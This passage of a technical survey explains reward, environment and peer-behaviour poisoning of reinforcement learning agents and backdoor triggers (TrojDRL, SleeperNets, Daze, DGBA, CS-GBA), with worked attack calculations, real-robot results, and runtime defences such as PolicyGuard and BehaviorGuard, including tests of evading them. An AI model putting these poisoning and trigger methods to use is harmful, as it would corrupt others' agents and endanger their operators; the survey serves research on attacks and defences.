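Q̂(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s, a) Q̂(s′, πᵀ(s′)).

Here ε is a margin, not the size of a perturbation. It makes πᵀ the only optimal policy and allows for small errors in what the agent learns.

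Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 and returns the agent to the same state, while B gives 0.6. The attacker wants the agent to learn B but can change only A's reward, to some value x. If B also returns to the same state, always taking B has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Taking A once and B from then on has a value of x + 0.9 · 6 = x + 5.4. For B to be better by at least ε, 6 ≥ x + 5.4 + 0.1 must hold, which gives x ≤ 0.5. The attacker therefore has to lower A's reward by at least 0.5.

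If B instead ends the episode, it is worth only 0.6, and taking A once before B is worth x + 0.9 · 0.6. The condition becomes

0.6 ≥ x + 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1,

which gives x ≤ −0.04. The change needed rises from 0.5 to 1.04, although both actions originally paid the same as before. An agent that takes A can still collect B's 0.6 one step later, so A has to be bad enough to outweigh that.

When both actions return to the same state, an attacker who can change both rewards only has to lower A's by 0.25 and raise B's by 0.25. When B ends the episode, raising its reward hardly helps, because this also makes it more attractive to take A first and B afterwards. Adding 1 to B's reward lets the attacker leave A's reward only 0.1 higher than it otherwise could.

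πᵀ has to beat every other policy, but Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that it is enough to compare it with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 4 actions, this reduces the number of comparisons from 1,048,575 to 30.

### Poisoning recorded rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applied this optimisation to a victim that learns offline. The victim first estimates the rewards and transitions from recorded experience, then computes the best policy for those estimates. In a small problem, it estimates each reward by averaging the recorded values. The attacker can read all the data, knows how the victim makes its estimates, and can change any recorded reward but not the states or actions.

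The attacker can teach such a learner any policy, for example by setting the reward to (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action. With the numbers above, these rewards are 0.01 and −0.09. Following πᵀ is then worth 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 from every state. Taking any other action and then following πᵀ is worth −0.09 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0, whichever state the action leads to, so the target action is better by 0.1 in every state.

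This construction proves that an attack exists, but it usually changes the rewards far more than necessary. Finding the smallest change that works is a convex problem, so standard software finds the true minimum. That minimum depends on how much worse the target policy was under the original rewards. Let G be the largest amount by which another action originally beats the target action in any state, plus ε. If the size of an attack is measured by its largest single reward change, Ma and colleagues show that the minimum lies between ½(1 − γ)G and ½(1 + γ)G. For A and B, when both return to the same state, G is 0.5, the bounds are 0.025 and 0.475, and the actual minimum is 0.25.

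A larger dataset protects the learner only against some kinds of attacker. Suppose the dataset has 100 records of A, and the attacker has to lower their average reward from 1.0 to 0.5. The attacker can lower every reward by 0.5, or change 25 of them from 1 to −1. If nothing limits the size of a reward, the attacker can change a single one to −49. Ma and colleagues obtained sparse attacks, which alter only a small fraction of the records, by minimising the sum of the changes.

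In their experiments, the attack sent agents along chosen paths in two grid worlds. The Euclidean norm of the changes to the rewards was about 12% of that of the original rewards in one grid and 3% in the other. A simulated vehicle that learned from 400 recorded steps should have driven to the origin, but changes of 0.65%, by the same measure, made it drive close to a point one unit away.

The vehicle example also shows that an attacker can teach only policies the learner is able to learn, however they change the rewards. The learner here is a linear quadratic regulator, which can learn only some of the policies in which the force is a linear function of position and velocity.

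The size of a change to the rewards does not determine whether the agent learns a different policy. In a world with two states, the agent received a reward of 1 for staying in place and 0 for moving. The attack swapped these rewards, and the agent learned to move. For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied *reward shaping*, a technique that speeds up learning without altering the best policy, and lowered all four rewards by 1. The total change was the same, but the agent still learned to stay.

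### Poisoning rewards as they arrive

Against an online learner, an attacker has to change each reward as it arrives, without seeing the data that will follow. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for Q-learning with a table of Q-values. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

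Here α is the learning rate and δ is the attacker's change to the reward, where δ must lie between −Δ and Δ. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, and sees the current table before choosing δ.

The attack is a decision process, as it was against trained agents, but its state now includes the agent's whole Q-table, which holds what it has learned so far, along with its latest transition and reward. The attacker's action is δ, and the agent's update rule produces the next table. The attacker minimises the expected number of steps at which the table conflicts with the target policy, which may cover only a few states.

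When A and B both return to the same state, their true Q-values are 10 and 9.6. If the agent has learned these values and takes A again, A's Q-value would normally stay at 10. With a learning rate of 0.9, changing the reward by −0.56 lowers it to about 9.5, so the agent now prefers B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same fall requires a change of −5. An *adaptive* attacker reads the agent's Q-table and uses it to choose the reward change at each step. A *non-adaptive* attacker makes the same change whenever the same transition occurs, regardless of what the agent has learned.

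Zhang and colleagues derived four thresholds for the budget Δ and illustrated them on a row of five states. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to walk left into a wall.

| Budget | Threshold | Consequence | Value for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state | The agent eventually learns the best policy | 0.0069 |
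| Below Δ₂ | ½(1 − γ) × the largest gap between the best action and the best target action | The attacker cannot keep the agent on the target policy, though it may not learn the best one | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | ½(1 + γ) × the largest amount by which another action beats the target actions | A non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | Found by simulation | A fast adaptive attack succeeds | 1 |

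A budget between Δ₁ and Δ₂, where these differ, may therefore be enough to prevent learning but not to teach the target policy. Both thresholds follow from a limit on how far the Q-values can move. Changes of at most Δ per step can shift a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. By lowering A's value and raising B's, the attacker can narrow the gap of 0.4 between them by at most 20Δ, so the agent is safe when Δ is below 0.02. The threshold above which a non-adaptive attack must succeed is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, but lowering A's reward and raising B's by slightly more than 0.2 each is enough. Attacks in the row of five states also succeeded below Δ₃, with a budget of 0.1.

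An adaptive attack can be much faster than a non-adaptive one. With a budget of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left the agent off the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With a budget of 1, the fast adaptive attack needed about 30 steps. The budgets differ, but a larger budget improved non-adaptive attacks only slightly. At a budget of 0.1, adaptive attacks no longer had an advantage.

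The difference in speed comes from exploration. A non-adaptive attack has to wait until the agent has tried every action in every state, and an agent that prefers to go left rarely reaches the right-hand end. If it picks one of the two directions at random on 10% of steps, it goes right only 5% of the time, so the chance of four moves to the right in a row is 1 in 160,000. In the worst case, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of states.

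The fast adaptive attack uses rewards to steer the agent to the target states. It teaches the desired action in the target state farthest from the start first, then works through the nearer ones without undoing what the agent has learned. In grid worlds, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided the budget is large and there are few target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies part of the bound on this time by 20. In tests on rows of 3 to 12 states, the adaptive attack's time grew linearly, while the non-adaptive attack's grew roughly exponentially.

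Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers with deep reinforcement learning. Attackers trained from scratch never achieved all the target actions, probably because they rarely found the states that mattered. When training started from the hand-built attack, the resulting attack was about twice as fast on one grid-world task.

Few real attackers could read a learner's Q-table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack called U2 that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and observes only the agents' actions. U2 provably comes close to the best white-box attack, but it attacks a sequence of agents, so this result may not hold when there is only one. Attackers can easily get access to the rewards when these come from users' clicks or purchases, or from the human ratings used to train language models.

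### Changing how the environment behaves

Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the true environment but not the agent's algorithm, and who assumes only that the agent is good at maximising reward. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to choose action B, and changes the rewards so that A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.6. Every choice of A then adds 0.1 to the agent's regret in the poisoned environment. An agent with a regret of 1,000 after a million steps has chosen A 10,000 times, or 1% of the time. A more efficient learner would adopt the attacker's policy sooner.

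The attack also becomes less visible as the agent learns, because the attacker changes the reward only when the agent takes A. Once the agent has settled on B, nearly all the rewards it receives are genuine. Over the million steps, the changes add up to 5,000, an average of 0.005 per step.

The attacker may find it easier to change the transitions than the rewards. In a warehouse, for instance, supply and demand determine how the stock changes, and a competitor may be able to influence both. An attacker who can change the rewards without limit can teach any policy, but Rakhsha and colleagues show that changing only the transitions is not always enough.

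Suppose an attacker can make A lead to a side state, where the agent spends one step without reward before it returns. With the original rewards, taking A once and B afterwards is worth 6.4, and always taking B is worth 6. If A leads to the side state with probability p, the value of taking A falls to 6.4 − 0.54p. The attack needs this value to be at most 5.9, so p must be at least 0.93. If the side state gives a reward of 0.3, however, the value of A is still 6.13 when p = 1, so the attack fails even if A always leads there.

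*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to attackers who change rewards and transitions together. The combined attack is always possible if the rewards have no limits, and it required less manipulation in the paper's experiments. It also works against agents that discount future rewards, while the earlier version covered only agents that maximise their average reward.

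Limits on the rewards can prevent an attack. In the example where B ends the episode, an attacker who can change only A's reward has to lower it to −0.04, which is impossible if the agent accepts only rewards between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change both rewards can barely succeed by setting A's to 0 and B's to 1, but this is not enough if the discount factor is 0.95.

Rangi and colleagues prove in *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, when rewards are bounded, an attacker who can change only the rewards or only the actions is not guaranteed to succeed. An attacker who can change both can teach any policy to any learner whose regret grows as slowly as theory allows, even without knowing the environment. The total amount of tampering required grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

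### Poisoning through another agent's behaviour

An attacker may be unable to change the victim's rewards or transitions but still control another agent that trains alongside it. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this implicit poisoning. The attacker changes the default policy of this other agent, the victim's peer, as little as possible while making πᵀ the victim's best response. The victim observes everything correctly and learns a policy that is sensible given how its peer behaves during training.

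Unlike an attacker who sets the rewards, this attacker can fail in very simple problems. Suppose the peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. The attacker wants doing nothing to be the victim's best choice by a margin of at least ε. If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average by choosing a and 1 − p by choosing b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack needs r ≥ 0.5 + ε. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.7, it works if the peer plays a between 40% and 60% of the time. With r = 0.55, it fails whatever the peer does. An attacker who controlled the rewards could raise r to 1 + ε, which would work for any peer behaviour.

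In larger problems, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim visits that state. If the peer cannot affect the transitions, and the victim visits every state whatever the peer does, the problem is easy to solve. The hardness result offers little protection, because an attacker needs to solve only their own case.

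Mohammadi and colleagues tested a search that changes the peer's policy in small steps. In a navigation task and a simulated warehouse where the attacker controlled demand, it found attacks that changed the peer's policy less than simple alternatives did. The target policy was harder to force on the victim when the attacker had less influence over the peer. It was also harder when the victim might settle for a slightly suboptimal policy, because the target then had to outperform other policies by a larger margin. The search requires a model of the environment. A second method, which uses neural networks, needs only a simulator to train the attacker and a stand-in for the victim in.

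### Hiding the true environment

A victim that knows how an attack works may be able to undo it. If an attacker always replaces environment X₁ with Y₁ and X₂ with Y₂, a victim that knows this rule can infer X₁ from Y₁. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, therefore choose the false environment at random, so that it reveals little or nothing about the true one. They aim to prevent useful learning, without steering the victim towards a target policy.

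In one example, an army sends out drones to learn whether its enemy has a strong air defence, which it initially considers 50% likely. Before the drones arrive, the enemy decides at random whether to put up a strong defence, regardless of what it really has. Whether or not the army sees a defence, the probability that the enemy really has a strong one is still 50%.

To measure what remains hidden, Lu and colleagues use the mutual information I(X; Y), which is the number of bits that the false environment Y reveals about the true environment X. The attacker minimises it within a budget. If using the wrong policy always costs more than some amount c, the victim's regret satisfies

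regret ≥ c · Pₑ, where H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂ n ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y).

Pₑ is the chance that the best possible guess about X is wrong, n is the number of possible environments, and H measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely environments and no information, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 23%. The actual rate is 50%, so the bound is loose in this case.

In an example with three states, the attack made the victim lose 44.3% of the return it could have obtained had it known the environment. Such a victim may not have a clear best response, because which policy is better can depend on the starting state. In a two-state example, one policy is worth 4.65 from the first state and 5.17 from the second, while another is worth 1.41 and 5.89.

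The word "invincible" in the title holds only under certain assumptions:

- The victim trains only in the false environment and has no other source of information about the true one.
- It doesn't learn from its experience after deployment.
- Each possible environment requires a different policy, and using the wrong one is costly.
- The attacker can keep up the same false environment throughout training.

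Under these conditions, no processing of the training data can recover the missing information. But the army in the example could send a few drones first and see what happened to them, which would break the second assumption. If one policy worked well with or without an air defence, hiding whether there was one would do little harm.

The attack does not require randomness either, because an attacker who showed the same false environment every time would also reveal nothing. With the costs that Lu and colleagues chose for their three-state example, the average cost of doing this would be 0.75, compared with 0.875 for an even random choice.

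The attacker can also create a false environment without knowing the transition probabilities, by shuffling the labels of the states during training. This suits small problems with arbitrary labels better than camera images, in which shuffled states would look absurd. In a test with Q-learning, the victim used the policy it had learned in the false environment, so its losses don't show how well an agent that knew about the attack would have done.

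### Access

The attacks differ more in what the attacker must know and control than in what they can achieve.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Offline reward poisoning, Ma and colleagues | Recorded rewards | The full dataset and how the victim learns from it |
| Adaptive reward poisoning, Zhang and colleagues | Each reward as it arrives | The environment, the algorithm and the current Q-table |
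| U2 | Rewards for a sequence of agents | Nothing in advance; observes the agents' actions |
| Environment poisoning, Rakhsha and colleagues | Rewards or transitions | The true environment, but not the algorithm |
| Combined poisoning, Rangi and colleagues | Rewards and actions | Nothing about the environment |
| Implicit poisoning, Mohammadi and colleagues | The behaviour of a peer | A model or simulator of the environment, and that the victim responds nearly optimally |
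| Hidden environment, Lu and colleagues | The whole training environment, or every observed state | The possible environments and their probabilities; less if shuffling labels is enough |

Implicit poisoning may be the easiest to carry out because it needs no access to the victim's software or data. U2 requires the least knowledge, but the attacker must still control the reward channel.

### Guarantees against poisoned rewards and data

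If an attacker cannot change any reward by more than the threshold Δ₁, a Q-learning agent eventually learns the best policy, whatever method the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Widening the gap between A and B from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, but this helps only if the attacker's budget does not grow with the rewards.

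The guarantee is weaker for agents that look further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold for A and B falls from 0.02 to 0.002. The proof also assumes a table of Q-values, so it does not cover deep networks. It requires learning rates that shrink over time and infinitely many visits to every state and action, and it gives no estimate of how long learning will take. The agents in the paper's experiments used a fixed learning rate of 0.9, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions.

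The lower bounds on the size of an attack give a different guarantee. In the offline example, an attacker must change at least one reward by 0.025 or more to teach B by a margin of 0.1. This bound applies only to that target policy and margin. A smaller attack may still teach another policy or prevent useful learning.

If an attacker can falsify only some of the records, a designer can limit how much each record affects the result. When 100 records all have a genuine value of 1.0, changing one to −49 halves their average, but the median stays at 1.0 until the attacker has changed 50. However, the median is also unaffected by genuine rare events, such as a crash penalty that appears in 1% of the records.

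Another option, which also works for classifiers, is to split the data into separate parts, train a policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. An altered record affects only the policy trained on its part. If 20 of 25 policies vote for A and 5 for B, an attacker who alters seven records can at most narrow the vote to 13 to 12, so A still wins. The designer can check this margin in every state without knowing which records are false. However, each policy learns from only a twenty-fifth of the data, so it may be worse even without an attack.

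None of these methods restores information that an attacker has removed entirely from the training data, so the agent needs data from elsewhere. In *Policy Resilience To Environment Poisoning Attacks On Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) let agents share knowledge of their environments, so that a poisoned agent can identify its real conditions at deployment and recover its performance. They tested this in experiments and do not claim a guarantee. The method would presumably fail if the attacker had also poisoned most of the agents that supply the shared knowledge.

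## Policies that misbehave only when a trigger appears

An agent that behaves badly in every state will probably fail its first test. A backdoor attacker avoids this by training the agent to behave well until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its observations.

Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the action the attacker wants, π the policy that normal training would produce and πᴮ the policy with the backdoor. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give the attacker two objectives:

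- **Attack success:** maximise E[πᴮ(a⁺|δ(s))], the probability of the target action when the trigger is present.
- **Stealth:** minimise E[|V(s; πᴮ) − V(s; π)|], where V is the expected return from s in the real environment without the trigger.

When actions are continuous, the attacker instead minimises the distance between the agent's action and a⁺.

The first objective doesn't account for the consequences of the action, so an attack can achieve 100% success and do little harm if a⁺ is usually a reasonable action. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, which aimed to reduce return as much as possible when the trigger appears. The attack also had to meet a third condition, that a normally trained policy does about equally well with and without the trigger. Without this condition, a patch that lowered return by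 hiding the ball would count as a backdoor.

A poisoning attacker can also corrupt a policy in states that are naturally rare, such as the roundabouts in the earlier driving example. This attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger at test time, but can't choose when the policy fails, and the fault lowers the agent's normal return. If the fault loses the agent 100 points in a state that occurs in one episode in 1,000, the average return falls by 0.1, and a designer who tests for long enough will find the fault. Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in normal use. The two cases can overlap, because a sticker that serves as a trigger could end up on a stop sign by accident. The proofs in *SleeperNets* assume that triggered states never occur naturally, but Rathbun and colleagues note that an attack can still work if such states are rare enough during training.

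### Why a few false rewards are enough

In TrojDRL, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations. At those steps, the attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

General reward poisoning has to outweigh the genuine rewards that the agent keeps receiving in the same states. But the trigger never appears in the genuine data, so no genuine rewards offset the false ones, and all 20,000 false rewards reinforce the same behaviour. The network must also distinguish triggered observations from ordinary ones, which is easy when the trigger is a fixed, high-contrast patch. Smaller patches required more poisoning.

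The penalty for other actions also matters. The learning algorithm in these experiments reinforces an action according to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the action's expected return minus the agent's average expected return in that state. If every action earned +1 under the trigger, the agent would learn that triggered states are good but would not learn to prefer a⁺.

### False rewards spread to earlier states

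An attacker who always gives a reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other action faces two problems, because the value of a state includes later rewards.

The agent may get a higher return by ignoring the trigger. Suppose c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target action earns c and ends the episode, and another action earns −c and leads to a state worth 5. The target action is worth 1, but the alternative is worth −1 + 0.9 · 5 = 3.5. Raising c to 3 would make the target action better, with a value of 3 compared with 1.5 for the alternative.

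A larger c, however, distorts what the agent does without the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears at random on 0.5% of steps and obeying it gives a reward of 40. An agent that obeys then gains an extra 0.2 per step on average, so a route that takes ten steps longer than another gains 2 points. If that route is worse by 1 point under the true reward, the agent will learn to take it anyway, and its normal return will fall. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some tasks fixed false rewards fail at one of the two objectives, however large c is and however many steps the attacker poisons.

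Their own attack, SleeperNets, adjusts two rewards each time it inserts the trigger. If s is the state that receives the trigger and s′ the state after it, the rewards are

- at the triggered step, 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′);
- at the step before, r − γV(δ(s)) + γV(s).

Here 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. The first formula stops future rewards from affecting the agent's decision. In the example above, the target action is still worth 1, while the alternative now brings a reward of −4.5 followed by a state worth 4.5 after discounting, for a total of 0. The second formula stops the false reward from changing the value of earlier actions. If s is worth 5 normally but only 1 with the trigger, the action that led there would look worse by 0.9 · 4 = 3.6, so the attacker adds 3.6 to that action's reward.

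If the attacker uses exact values of V, every ordinary state keeps its true value and the best policy in the poisoned environment satisfies both objectives, though deep reinforcement learning may not find that policy. The attacker doesn't know V, so it waits until an episode has finished, estimates V from the discounted rewards that followed, and alters the record before the agent learns from it. *SleeperNets* calls this an *outer-loop* attack. In an *inner-loop* attack such as TrojDRL, the attacker has to decide at each step, without knowing how the episode will end.

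### From control of training to a malicious simulator

TrojDRL considers two attackers. The stronger, which might be a company that trains agents for others, can alter observations, actions and rewards. The weaker supplies only the training environment and can alter observations and rewards but not actions. Kiourti and colleagues tested both in six Atari games, using a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the newest image as the trigger. When the patch was present, agents trained with the targeted attack took the attacker's chosen action 99–100% of the time.

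In Breakout, the agent poisoned by the weaker attacker lost a life after an average of 26 consecutive triggered frames, compared with 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the poisoned agent survived for 621 frames and the normal agent for 613, so the backdoor was not apparent in normal play. An agent trained to act at random under the trigger lost a life after 20 frames, though such untargeted attacks required more poisoning.

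SleeperNets also changes only observations and rewards. According to Rathbun and colleagues, it needs no more access than TrojDRL, because in both cases the attacker has broken into the machine that trains the agent. The comparison below uses the version of TrojDRL that does not change actions. Each cell gives the rate at which the agent took the target action, followed by its normal return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

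| Task | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| Merging on a highway | 57.2 / 91.4 | 100 / 99.0 |
| Navigation by a robot car | 86.7 / 81.3 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Bitcoin trading | 97.5 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Car Racing | 73.0 / 26.6 | 100 / 97.0 |
| Breakout | 99.8 / 97.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Q*bert | 98.4 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Fixed rewards worked well in the two Atari games but much less reliably in the road-driving tasks. The averages cover only three training runs, and normal return sometimes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for SleeperNets in the robot car task.

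The attacker reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in trading by poisoning only while the success rate was below 100%. In highway merging, SleeperNets passed 95% success with 0.25% of steps poisoned. TrojDRL needed ten times as many poisoned steps to pass 90%, and normal return then fell by 11%. SleeperNets ran without its first correction in this test, so that correction can't explain the difference. With the correction, the false rewards can become very large, and a victim who checks for outliers might notice them.

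Rathbun, Lin and colleagues removed the attacker's access to rewards in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (February 2026). Their attacker publishes a simulator that other people use to train robots. Such a simulator typically receives an action and returns the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward, so the attacker can neither see nor change rewards.

The Daze attack penalises the agent in another way for not taking the target action. The simulator occasionally returns an observation with the trigger. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. In a task where the agent normally earns 1 point per step and random actions earn 0.2, eight such steps reduce its total reward by 6.4 points.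 Because the penalty comes from the victim's own reward function, the attack works in any task where acting at random earns less than acting sensibly, which is true of almost any task worth training for.

The simulator added the trigger to 1% of steps in the first three tasks below, which involve simulated bodies with continuous actions, and to 0.3% of steps in the Atari games.

| Task | Target action, Daze | Target action, SleeperNets | Normal return, Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned |
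|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 100% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 466 | 477 |

These results show that an attacker does not need access to the reward channel. They are weaker evidence that Daze is the better attack for continuous actions, because SleeperNets was designed for a fixed list of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt it. Also, the trigger in the first three tasks was an extra input added only to mark triggered and "dazed" states, and an attacker could hardly rely on a real robot having one.

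Two further tasks used depth-camera images. In simulation, Daze induced the target action 92.3% of the time in a robot crossing an intersection and 93.2% in a robot waiter, though the waiter lost about 11% of its normal return. On real robots, the trigger made the intersection robot drive into another robot and made the waiter turn sharply and drop the ball it was carrying. These runs show that the backdoor can still work after transfer to physical robots, but they don't measure how often it does.

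### A printed trigger on a real robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, does measure success on a real robot. The robot was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor that changed the camera image but not the LiDAR readings, so the robot's full observation was different each time it met the patch.

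The DGBA attack uses a diffusion model to generate many versions of the patch, varies their size and brightness, and trains the policy on them. It poisons the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these affect learning most. All training took place in simulation. The table shows how often the real robot reached its goal without the patch, and how often it carried out the attacker's command, such as turning or stopping, after seeing the patch. BadRL is an earlier attack that poisons only selected states.

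| Attack | Reached goal without patch | Obeyed patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets had the lowest success rate here despite its perfect scores in simulation. With a single fixed patch, DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the changing LiDAR readings. But varied patches would also help with changes in lighting and viewpoint, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

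The comparison also favours DGBA because its algorithm updates the policy directly towards the attacker's commands, whereas the older attacks have to work through rewards. The paper describes an attacker who can only insert triggers into training data, but such an attacker could not update the policy directly. The results show that a printed trigger can control a real robot, provided the attacker controls the training process.

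### Backdoors in recorded data

In offline learning, the attacker can alter a fixed dataset, but careless poisoning is unlikely to work against some algorithms. These *conservative* algorithms assign low values to actions unlike those in the data, so an agent may never learn an unusual action even if the attacker labels it with a high reward.

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack to get around this. It changes at most 5% of the records and selects those with the largest *temporal-difference error*,

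|r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|,

which is how far a record disagrees with the value estimates of a model that the attacker has trained on the clean data. Such records have the most influence on learning. The attacker then makes three changes to each:

1. **Trigger.** One sensor reading that normally moves together with others takes its 95th-percentile value, while the others stay as they were. A robot might report a high speed while its joints barely move. Each reading is normal, but the combination is rare.
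2. **Action.** A few small steps along the gradient turn the recorded action into a worse one that still resembles the data.
3. **Reward.** The record receives a high reward.

The paper reports that on three simulated walking tasks, its attack was more successful against conservative algorithms than earlier methods were, and preserved normal performance. The attacker needs no access to training but must be able to rewrite observations, actions and rewards. Because every reading stays within its normal range, a filter that checks readings one at a time would miss the trigger. Staying within that range also makes the trigger more likely to occur by accident.

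An attacker can tamper with even less if the agent learns by imitation, as in *behavioural cloning*, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions without using rewards. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a red 3-by-3-pixel patch to some racing-game frames in which the expert was already accelerating. They changed no actions, so every poisoned record still showed a correct decision, but the network learned to associate the patch with accelerating. Behavioural cloning doesn't pass value estimates from one state to another, so the attacker needs no equivalent of SleeperNets' corrections.

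Poisoning 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, was enough for the patch to make the agent accelerate 96.5% of the time, compared with 30.8% for an agent trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned agent scored 839 on average, compared with 841 for the clean agent. A patch of random noise, which is harder to spot, made the agent accelerate 80.4% of the time. When all acceleration frames contained the patch, the agent drove far worse without it, presumably because it had no examples of accelerating when the patch was absent.

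The attacker must still choose when to show the trigger, because acceleration does no harm on a straight road. Kalra and colleagues allowed 100 triggered frames per episode. Showing the red patch at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When they showed it only while the agent was almost certain of some other action, the average fell to −4,732, although results varied greatly between episodes. The noise patch with the same timing lowered the score from 858 to 577. To time the trigger this way, the attacker must be able to read the agent's action probabilities, as in the strategically timed attack.

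### Defences while the agent is running

Defences designed for classifiers did poorly against TrojDRL. One groups training examples by the network's internal activity and looks for a suspicious cluster, but there were too few poisoned examples to form a separate cluster. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch that forces a particular output. It found something close to the real trigger when the backdoor produced one fixed action, but failed when the backdoor produced random actions. Two defences from 2026 monitor the agent's behaviour instead of searching for the trigger.

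*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a defence that observes only states and actions. The defender first records 20,000 episodes in an environment known to be free of triggers, then trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to predict the final reward from these recordings. At each step of deployment, the defender combines the episode so far with the endings of recorded episodes and measures how uncertain the model is about the current step. High uncertainty means that the agent's behaviour is unlike anything in the recordings.

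The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for pixel patches in three Atari games and 0.859 in four two-player games where the trigger was a sequence of moves by the opponent. STRIP, an older defence that needs the action probabilities, did better on patches, with 0.900. But when the attacker hard-coded the bad behaviour as a separate policy switched on by the trigger, STRIP fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

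A detector with this AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Against a recent attack in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If 100 of 10,000 steps contain the trigger, that makes about 75 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so a defender who stopped the agent at every alarm would usually be interrupting normal play.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and chose bad actions that it would not detect as abnormal. In two two-player games, the agent did not learn the backdoor until the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the data, and by then it played visibly worse. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one way of evading the defence.

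BehaviorGuard, by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, observes the agent's action probabilities and intervenes when they look wrong. For each action k, the defender needs the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of its probability in clean runs. The drift score at each step is

½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)².

Suppose two actions each have a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 16. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the defence has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs.

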